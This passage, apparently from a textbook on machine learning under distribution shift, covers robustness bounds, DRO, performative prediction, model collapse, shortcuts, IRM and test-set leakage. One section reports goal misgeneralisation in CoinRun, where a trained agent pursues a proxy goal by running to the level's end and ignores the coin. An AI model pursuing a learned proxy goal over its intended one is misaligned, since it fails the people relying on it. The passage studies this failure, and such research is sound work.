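Every other method can fail here too. The even points could equally all have label 0, and neither the training labels nor the unlabelled deployment cases distinguish the two possibilities. Any rule's error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so under at least one of them a learner has at least an even chance of returning a rule with an error rate of 50% or more. A similar construction shows that every learner can fail when λ is small and Δ is large. The three-term bound guarantees success when both Δ and λ are small, without needing the covariate-shift assumption.

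This is consistent with the earlier result on harmless selection, because here the even points never enter the sample and no single cut can produce alternating labels.

Giving the even points a tiny probability in training would help only if the sample were enormous. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be unlabelled cases from Q. Importance weights don't solve the problem either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks with identical training data in which weighting lowers the error rate from 100% to zero in one and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

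### A bound based on distance

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance W(P, Q), the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. If every papaya on the next island were 2 units softer and otherwise the same, W would be 2. Let J_P be the lowest expected loss attainable on P, and let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. Their bound for ERM, slightly rearranged, is

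expected loss of f̂ on Q ≤ J_P + L · W(P, Q) + sampling term

The sampling term shrinks like 1/√n, while more training data does nothing to the L · W term.

This bound has no λ because each data point includes the outcome as well as the inputs, so a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes increases W. The bound is simpler as a result, but in a prediction problem, estimating W requires labels from Q, just as estimating λ did. The bound also rests on different assumptions, namely that the data and the loss are bounded and that the loss doesn't jump as a data point moves. Logistic loss meets these conditions on bounded data, but 0–1 loss does not, so the bound gives no guarantee about error rates.

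One example shows that the dependence on distance can't be improved in general. A decision w between 0 and 1 has a loss of |1 − w · z|, and z is always 1 in training. ERM chooses w = 1, which has no training loss. If z is always 1.5 in use, the loss is 0.5, which equals L · W because L is 1 and the distance is 0.5. Choosing w = 2/3 would have given no loss in use.

### Conditions missing from the training data

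Deployment sometimes brings conditions that were absent during the training period. The basic obstacle, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, is that two deployment problems can match on everything available to the learner but differ in a region where the training distribution has no cases and the labels are unconstrained.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, derives a lower bound on excess risk in an environment that switches between calm and crisis. Suppose the training data are all from calm periods, a crisis comes next with probability 10%, and 40% of crisis cases are of a kind that never occurs in calm periods. A learner can only guess the labels of those cases. If the true labels could be either of two opposite sets, its guesses are wrong at least half the time under one of them. Its expected excess risk in that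 case is at least 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 2%, however many calm examples it trains on.

The theorem as stated gives twice this amount, but with the paper's definition of divergence, the proof supports only the smaller figure. The argument also requires that nothing known about calm periods constrains the labels in a crisis. If a physical law held in both, for example, the learner could do better.

Once the sample includes crises, the worst-case excess shrinks as the effective number of observations grows. That number can be far below n because each regime tends to last many days. If the daily chance of entering a crisis is 1% and the daily chance of leaving one is 4%, 2,000 trading days contain only 10 nearly independent blocks by Poudel's count.

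Poudel also tested the framework on 25 years of data from ten stock indices. A penalty calculated from the share of crisis days that followed had a correlation of 0.73 with the gap between training error and later error, but this is weak evidence because the gap is calculated from the same shares. The result for a penalty using only past data is more informative. Its correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could easily tell calm days from crisis days, but the past data gave no useful estimate of how many crisis days were coming.

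### Minimising the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the main alternative to ERM when a shift seems likely. The developer specifies a set U of plausible deployment distributions, and training looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss:

min over f in F of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

If the real Q belongs to U, the expected loss in deployment is at most this worst-case value, apart from sampling error. This guarantee does not hold for a Q outside U. Sahoo and colleagues' method for biased samples is a case of DRO in which Γ determines the set U.

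With a Wasserstein set, U contains every distribution within a distance r of the training data. Li and colleagues show that only the part of the shift beyond r then contributes to the L · W term. However, the bound gains a penalty for the largest rise in loss that a shift within r could cause, so the total may not improve. In the example with the loss |1 − w · z|, DRO with any r below 1 makes the same choice as ERM, and its bound is never lower than ERM's.

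Robust satisficing, an alternative to DRO, accepts a fixed amount of extra training loss in return for less sensitivity to shift. In the same example, an allowance of 0.2 leads to w = 0.8. The loss at z = 1.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the loss at z = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In this comparison, DRO has the advantage when the modeller knows the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the modeller knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

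An uncertainty set U based on distance may include many distributions that would never occur. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead divided the training data into known groups and let U contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of the worst group.

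They used three datasets. Waterbirds has pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. CelebA asks for the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men are its smallest group. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, with groups that depend partly on words such as "never". These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

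| Dataset and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | DRO, average | DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty on weights | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
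| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, DRO made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI. The networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was near zero for every group and DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. Importance weights lose their effect in such networks for much the same reason. When a penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, ERM lost accuracy on the rare groups but DRO did not.

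On CelebA with the strong penalty, DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points and raised accuracy for the worst group, blond men, by 49 points. Whether this trade-off is good depends on how common blond men are where the model is used. They made up less than 1% of the training data.

The method also requires a group label for every training example, so developers have to find out in advance, by other means, which distinctions matter. The guarantee covers new mixtures of the labelled groups but not new kinds of images, such as birds photographed in snow. Small groups also have large sampling gaps. In the DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group.

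### Models that change their own data

Sometimes using a model causes the shift. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses D(θ) for the data distribution that results when people act on the model with parameters θ. The model's risk in deployment is its expected loss under D(θ), so changing the model also changes the data it is evaluated on.

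"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show how a prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. An input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. We take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

With squared loss and unlimited data, ERM finds the true probability under the current distribution, so each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.1, 0.125, then 0.131, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the data the model produces returns the same model.

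The stable point does not have the lowest risk in use. For a general θ that risk is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2.

| Model | θ | Prediction when X = +1 | Real probability | Squared loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable under retraining | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Lowest risk in use | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

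The model with the lowest risk makes exaggerated predictions. They are wrong by 5 points, but they push the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. This is harmless for a coin, but a bank that minimised the same quantity could benefit from making some customers more certain to default, which few people would want from a credit model. So even the lowest risk in deployment can be the wrong target when the loss measures only accuracy.

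Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the limit on the data's response as εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how far the distribution moves per unit change in θ, β measures the smoothness of the loss and γ is its minimum curvature. Without any one of these assumptions, retraining can fail to converge.

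A traffic model might predict jams on whichever of two roads was busier yesterday. If all drivers avoid that road, the other one jams, and the retrained model reverses its prediction every day. A small change in the prediction has a large effect on traffic, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out that such sudden responses can quickly destabilise retraining.

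Every stable point is close to the model with the lowest risk in use if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too sharply with the data, and the data don't change too sharply with the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general, being stable doesn't imply having the lowest risk in use, or vice versa. These results assume that D stays fixed, so that using the same model twice produces the same distribution. People who learn how a scoring system works may respond differently the second time.

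### Training on a model's own output

Text and images from generative models end up in the training data of later models, which creates another feedback loop. The simplest case is a model that learns only an average. Each generation fits the mean of n examples, whose variance is σ², and then produces examples for the next generation. The first generation trains on real data, and its mean has an expected squared error of σ²/n. What happens afterwards depends on the data that later generations use:

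| Training data for each later generation | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 |
| 90% previous output, 10% fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The errors are multiples of σ²/n. In the first row, each generation adds its own sampling error and nothing corrects it. In the second row, fresh data removes a tenth of the accumulated error each generation. This is performative prediction with ε = 0.9, whereas training on output alone has ε = 1, the value at which the convergence condition fails. In the third row, generation t adds only 1/t of the new examples' sampling error, and the sum of 1/t² never exceeds 1.65. However, the pool grows every generation, so it needs more and more storage and computing.

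Rare cases can also disappear through sampling. An expression that makes up one in a thousand phrases has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If a model can produce only what its sample contained, an expression missing from the sample never reappears.

Experiments show the same dependence on real data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model on the previous generation's output, and the models got worse at predicting real text. The damage was minor when each generation kept 10% of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. This avoided collapse in language and image models, and they proved that the error stays bounded for linear regression.

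Training a model on its own output can improve it if something external evaluates that output, such as the checking program in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

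## Models that tie in training and differ in deployment

A change in the data harms some models far more than others, even when they did equally well in training. ERM ranks models by training loss alone, so it selects a rule that will fail in deployment over the one the developers intended if the failing rule has a slightly lower training loss. If the two tie, the choice between them depends on details of the training procedure, such as the network's random starting weights.

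Rules of this kind usually rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not in deployment. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the ink. But a model meant to help with the diagnosis will receive photographs of unmarked lesions.

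### When colour predicts better than shape

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset simple enough to work out by hand what ERM will learn. Colored MNIST starts from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. Each digit is then red or green, and the colour matches the final label at a rate that depends on the environment, meaning the source of the data:

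| Environment | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

With the two training environments pooled in equal parts, colour is right 85% of the time. Suppose the shape of a digit points to one label and its colour to the other. The two labels are about equally common and the two sources of error are independent, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the colour's label are

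(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 1.9

which is a probability of about 65%. The rule with the fewest errors therefore follows the colour on every image. Shape affects how confident the best model is (94% when shape and colour agree, 65% when they don't), but never which label it predicts.

The colour rule has an error rate of 15% on the training distribution and 90% in the test environment, a distribution gap of 75 points. The shape rule errs on 25% of cases in both, so its gap is zero. More data from the training environments would only make ERM more certain to choose colour. These are the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues measured, with the theoretical best for shape alone in the last row:

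| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

No rule can exceed 85% accuracy on the training distribution, so the ERM network must have fitted some of the random label flips in its sample. Using the intended rule lowers training accuracy by at least 10 points, and a developer who compared models on data like the training data would reject it.

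### Equal on held-out data, unequal elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues call cases like the ink and the colours structural failures, because the best model for the training distribution is the wrong model for deployment. Every well-trained model should therefore fail in the same way. They focused on a different problem, underspecification, in which the same training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

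To look for it, they trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and compared the results on stress tests, which are datasets designed to probe behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't cover. For image recognition they used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger one that shared a single pretraining run. The figures are average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

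| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of a model with practically identical accuracy on ordinary images differed by several percentage points on pixelated ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copy would do better. On ObjectNet, average accuracy hides much of the variation between copies. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same categories.

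Underspecification accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy here, though. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average. The standard deviation was 2.4 points, so even the best of the 50 copies probably scored only about 25%. Nearly all of the drop is common to every copy, so choosing a better seed would recover little of it.

The seed mattered more in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's preference for one sex and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3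 to 0.7. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task, so a developer could choose a model that relied less on gender without giving up much accuracy.

Ten networks for detecting eye disease showed a similar pattern. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training, although there were only 287 such photographs.

### Why training settles on some features

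When several rules fit equally well, training tends to return one that is simple and quick to learn. For example, suppose two inputs each determine the number y exactly in training, with x₁ = y and x₂ = 10y. The model a·x₁ + b·x₂ fits perfectly whenever a + 10b = 1. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero, changes b ten times as fast as a, because x₂ is ten times as large. Each unit of b also adds ten times as much to the prediction. x₂'s contribution therefore grows 100 times as fast as x₁'s, and when learning stops, about 99% of the prediction comes from x₂.

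The result is also the simplest solution by a common measure, the length of the weight vector. If x₂ changes sign in deployment, the model predicts about −0.98y. A model that used x₁ alone would have had the same training loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which predicting from the cause of the outcome takes a weight of a million and predicting from its effect takes a weight of about a millionth. They suggest that much the same happens in large networks, since a patch of green texture is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. This extension of the linear result is plausible, but they argue for it only informally. D'Amour and colleagues' results also limit how much a preference for simple features can explain, because if it fully determined what a network learns, every seed would lead to the same shortcut.

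Similarly, a network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds either by recognising the birds or by using the background and memorising the exceptions. With standard training, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, but only 60% of new images in the worst combination of bird and background. The low score on new exceptions suggests that training produced something closer to the second solution.

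### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, training maximises average reward, and several policies can earn the same reward just as several classifiers can have the same loss. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

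When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. In an ordinary failure under distribution shift, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. They expect goal misgeneralisation when the substitute goal depends on simpler features than the real one, or gives more frequent signs of progress.

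A success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong target. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape when the training data favoured neither. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it usually followed colour.

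In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels was enough to break the tie and greatly reduce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when they were spread over the last 20% of each level. If such levels are much rarer, they hardly affect the average reward. When they make up one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin in them loses at most 0.1% of its reward.

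*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes a different objective. An agent's regret is the best attainable reward minus the reward it gets, and training minimises the largest expected regret instead of maximising the average reward. Running past the coin then produces high regret even if levels with the coin in an unusual place are rare, and the paper proves that this objective prevents the failure in its setting. Training must still include some of those levels when it takes the maximum.

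### Invariant risk minimisation

Rare exceptions are one source of information about which feature to trust. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses another, the way a relationship varies between sources of data. Pooling the two Colored MNIST environments hides the fact that colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. IRM keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w on top of it that

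minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e. A classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-only classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both, so it satisfies the condition.

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the exact version hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. The model's score is multiplied by a number w, which is fixed at 1, and the objective becomes

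Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

A nonzero slope means that scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment. The best colour-based model for the pooled data is 85% confident. With cross-entropy, its slope is +0.087 in the first environment, where it is too confident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is not confident enough. The slopes cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM leaves the model unchanged, but the sum of their squares is positive. For the best shape-based model, both slopes are zero.

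The penalty is small compared with colour's advantage in cross-entropy. Colour alone gives an average of 0.42 and shape alone gives 0.56, so the penalty's weight, λ, has to reach about 20 before shape has the lower penalised loss. Choosing λ by accuracy in the training environments would favour zero.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM and IRM on Colored MNIST under different ways of choosing their settings, holding out each environment in turn and averaging the results. Choosing settings by accuracy on the training environments gave 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. Choosing them by accuracy on the held-out environment gave 58.5% for ERM and 70.2% for IRM. IRM's advantage on this dataset thus depended on information from the environment it was supposed to generalise to. The paper concludes that a method without a procedure for choosing its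 settings is incomplete.

IRM also needs environments that differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset don't help, because they have the same distribution. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to new environments, but their proof requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. They have no such theorem for nonlinear models, although two environments were enough in their experiment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later described variants of Colored MNIST on which the practical IRM penalty fails to find the stable feature.

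IRM's invariance condition can also be the wrong one to enforce. Under label shift, for example when flu is more common at one hospital than another, the probability of flu given a symptom changes, so IRM would penalise the use of symptoms. Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal structures require incompatible kinds of invariance, and that enforcing the wrong one discards useful information. Their method is designed to infer from the data which kind is attainable. It achieved the best accuracy on three standard image benchmarks, but it needs environments that vary enough for the structures to be distinguished.

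### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Its success depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training environments, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20% and the shape rule has 25%, so group DRO still favours colour.

If the developer instead forms four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of them. The shape rule is wrong on 25% of the images in each group, so it has the lower worst-group error. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that group DRO, with groups based on the label and the misleading feature, reached 73.1% accuracy in the worst group and 74.8% on average on Colored MNIST.

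Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the model on the weighted loss. This adds less than 5% to the running time. Because small groups have larger sampling gaps, they also add a term C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

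A simpler alternative samples every group equally often. After tuning all three methods, they obtained these average and worst-group accuracies on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences:

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, worst 63.7% | 95.1%, worst 88.0% | 93.5%, worst 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, worst 47.8% | 92.9%, worst 83.3% | 92.9%, worst 88.9% |
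| MultiNLI | 82.8%, worst 66.4% | 81.2%, worst 64.8% | 81.4%, worst 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, most of the improvement came from sampling the groups equally. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, because some groups are harder to fit and equal weights don't make their losses equal.

More recent experiments also show that group information helps. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of each network. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA ranged from 20% to 84% across settings, while the averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs that fell below a minimum accuracy.

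Labelling groups is expensive, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the available methods by how many labels they need. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, several other methods need labels only for the validation data used to choose settings, and a few need none. But labels don't help with a group that has no training examples. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ERM's worst-group accuracy was 64.9% when the background matched the bird in 95% of training images and 46.4% when it always matched. When the background always matches, the training set contains no water birds on land, so group DRO can't give them more weight.

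The make-up of a group can also change between training and deployment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the rare group in the Waterbirds dataset, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods fell. The same paper notes that Waterbirds labels three species of land bird as water birds, so small differences between methods on this dataset mean little.

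### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

Domain generalisation is a harder version of the problem, in which a developer has labelled data from several sources, or domains, and the model must work on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM on the pooled data with eight specialised methods across seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. Every method used the same network, data augmentation and tuning budget.

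ERM averaged 67.0% on unseen domains, IRM 66.0% and group DRO with domains as groups 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 67.2%. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, probably because of a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that these results don't refute the earlier methods, some of which might improve with the same care.

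The datasets partly explain this. In all of them except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right for a given image. If a flexible model learns the correct label for each image from the pooled data, those labels then still apply in a new domain, so ERM already has a suitable target. On Colored MNIST, where the relation between image and label does change, the nine methods scored between 57.6% and 70.2% with settings chosen on the held-out domain, the widest spread of any dataset. With settings chosen on the training domains, they all scored within half a point of each other.

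Later work has mostly supported the result. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and beat the specialised methods of the time on the same benchmark, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still calls the strength of pooled ERM a "persistent puzzle". Rerunning an experiment can change the results by more than methods usually differ. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, the benchmark's published averages are 46.1% for ERM and 47.6% for CORAL. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, ERM scored 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%.

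Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the comparison to models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that eight specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, with no method best throughout. Their results are somewhat more favourable to the methods than this conclusion implies. When training used several domains, three of the eight had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input type. One of them, MOOSA, which adds extra training tasks such as predicting one type of input from another, gained between 1 and 8 points. Its largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults, where it raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%. A model trained on the target domain scored 99.9%, so even in this case most of the gap remained.

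Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds are compatible with its lack of gains on the domain benchmark. On Waterbirds, the developer names the misleading feature in advance, and the test measures robustness to that feature. When the test domain is unseen, the list of known domains gives the developer little information about how the new one will differ.

Pairs of inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same bird against two backgrounds, can also supply the missing information. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) computes a fixed network's features for both members of each pair, finds the directions in which they differ most, and removes those directions before fitting a classifier. This improved average accuracy under shift for all eight training objectives tested, including ERM and group DRO, on variants of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. The pairs have to cover every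 feature that might mislead the model. On a dataset of cars with two misleading features, the background and a nearby object, combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either type alone.

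## What held-out test data can and cannot reveal

Developers usually judge a model by its error on a test set, a random part of the data that they keep out of training. On Colored MNIST, this check would have favoured the colour rule, which failed when the colours changed. But a test set does measure population risk, and its estimate is tighter and easier to compute than the bounds calculated from the training sample.

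### Why a fresh test set needs no capacity term

Those bounds include a penalty for the richness of the class because ERM uses the sample to choose its model. A test set that nobody has looked at plays no part in that choice. Once training ends, the losses of f̂ on the test examples are independent draws with mean R(f̂), so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it would to any model named in advance. For m test examples and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 95%,

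|test error − R(f̂)| ≤ √( ln(40) / (2m) )

With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error on the measured error rate is about 1.4 percentage points either way, whether the model is a threshold rule or a network with billions of parameters. The test would expose the memorising classifier, because its error rate would be near 50%.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so an exact calculation for error rates gives a smaller margin. With 10,000 examples, the exact margin is at most about 1 point, and about 0.4 points if the model is right 95% of the time. Small test sets are much less informative. With 100 examples, Hoeffding's margin is 14 points.

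Comparing two models on the same examples is often more precise than measuring either one, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on 2% of 10,000 cases, the margin of error on the difference between their error rates is about 0.3 percentage points.

### Cross-validation and learning curves

Examples held out for testing cannot be used for training, which is a problem when data is scarce. Cross-validation divides the data into k parts, often five or ten. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts and tests it on that one, then averages the k error rates. Each example is therefore used to test one model and to train the other k − 1.

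The average estimates the error of the training method, not the final model, at a smaller sample size (80% of the data when k is 5), so it tends to be slightly too high. The k results are also not independent, because their training sets overlap, and in an extreme case this makes the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose half of a market's papayas are tasty, a sample of 100 contains exactly 50 tasty ones, and the method always predicts the majority label in its training data. With one tasty papaya left out, the training data has 49 tasty and 50 not, so the method wrongly predicts "not tasty". It is wrong about every other papaya for the same reason, so leaving out one at a time gives an estimated error rate of 100% for a method that is wrong about half of all new papayas.

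A learning curve repeats the comparison of training and held-out error at several sample sizes. These figures are invented:

| Training examples | Restricted class, training error | Restricted class, held-out error | Rich class, training error | Rich class, held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 21% | 0% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 10% |

For an exact minimiser, the training and held-out errors on average bracket the best risk the class can reach. The best model in the class, f_F, has an average error of R(f_F) on the sample, and the minimiser fits the sample at least as well, so its training error is at most R(f_F) on average. Its population risk, which the held-out error estimates, can't be below R(f_F). For the restricted class, both errors have reached 20%, so more data of the same kind won't help. The rich class still has a gap of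 9 points and its held-out error is falling, so more data would probably help.

Besides a restricted model class, high training error can come from noisy labels, an optimiser that stopped too soon, or a surrogate loss that led to the wrong model, as in the θx example.

A wide gap between training and held-out accuracy does not always mean that more data would help. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of 90 percentage points, but no amount of data would have improved its predictions. The slope of held-out error against training set size is a better guide. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiment, halving the error took about five times as much data.

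### Leakage and duplicates

All of this assumes the test examples are independent of training. Leakage occurs when training uses information about the test cases that would not be available for new ones.

The simplest form of leakage is a test example with a copy in the training set. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. A network that has memorised its training images classifies the copies correctly. If it misclassifies 20% of new images and 10% of the test images are copies, its test error is 18%.

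Less obvious copies can do more harm. Several X-rays of one patient look alike, so a random split lets a network recognise patients instead of diseases. Putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this. The right split depends on how people will use the model. Developers have to hold out whole databases if the model will answer questions about new ones, and test on data from after the training period if it will forecast next year.

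Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They examined civil war prediction in detail, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained information about the test cases. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in these studies, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

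### Using one test set many times

A test set also loses its independence when developers use its results to decide what to try next. Testing many models makes the results only slightly less precise if the models are chosen in advance. If a developer chooses 1,000 models beforehand and tests them all on 10,000 examples, the union bound raises the margin of error from 1.4 percentage points to 2.3, and this wider margin applies to whichever model scores best.

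Adaptive choices, in which each new model depends on earlier scores, are much more dangerous. Suppose a contestant submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers to a test with m cases. Each scores close to 50%. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote over all k sets. The vote's expected score on the test is about

Φ( 0.8 · √(k/m) )

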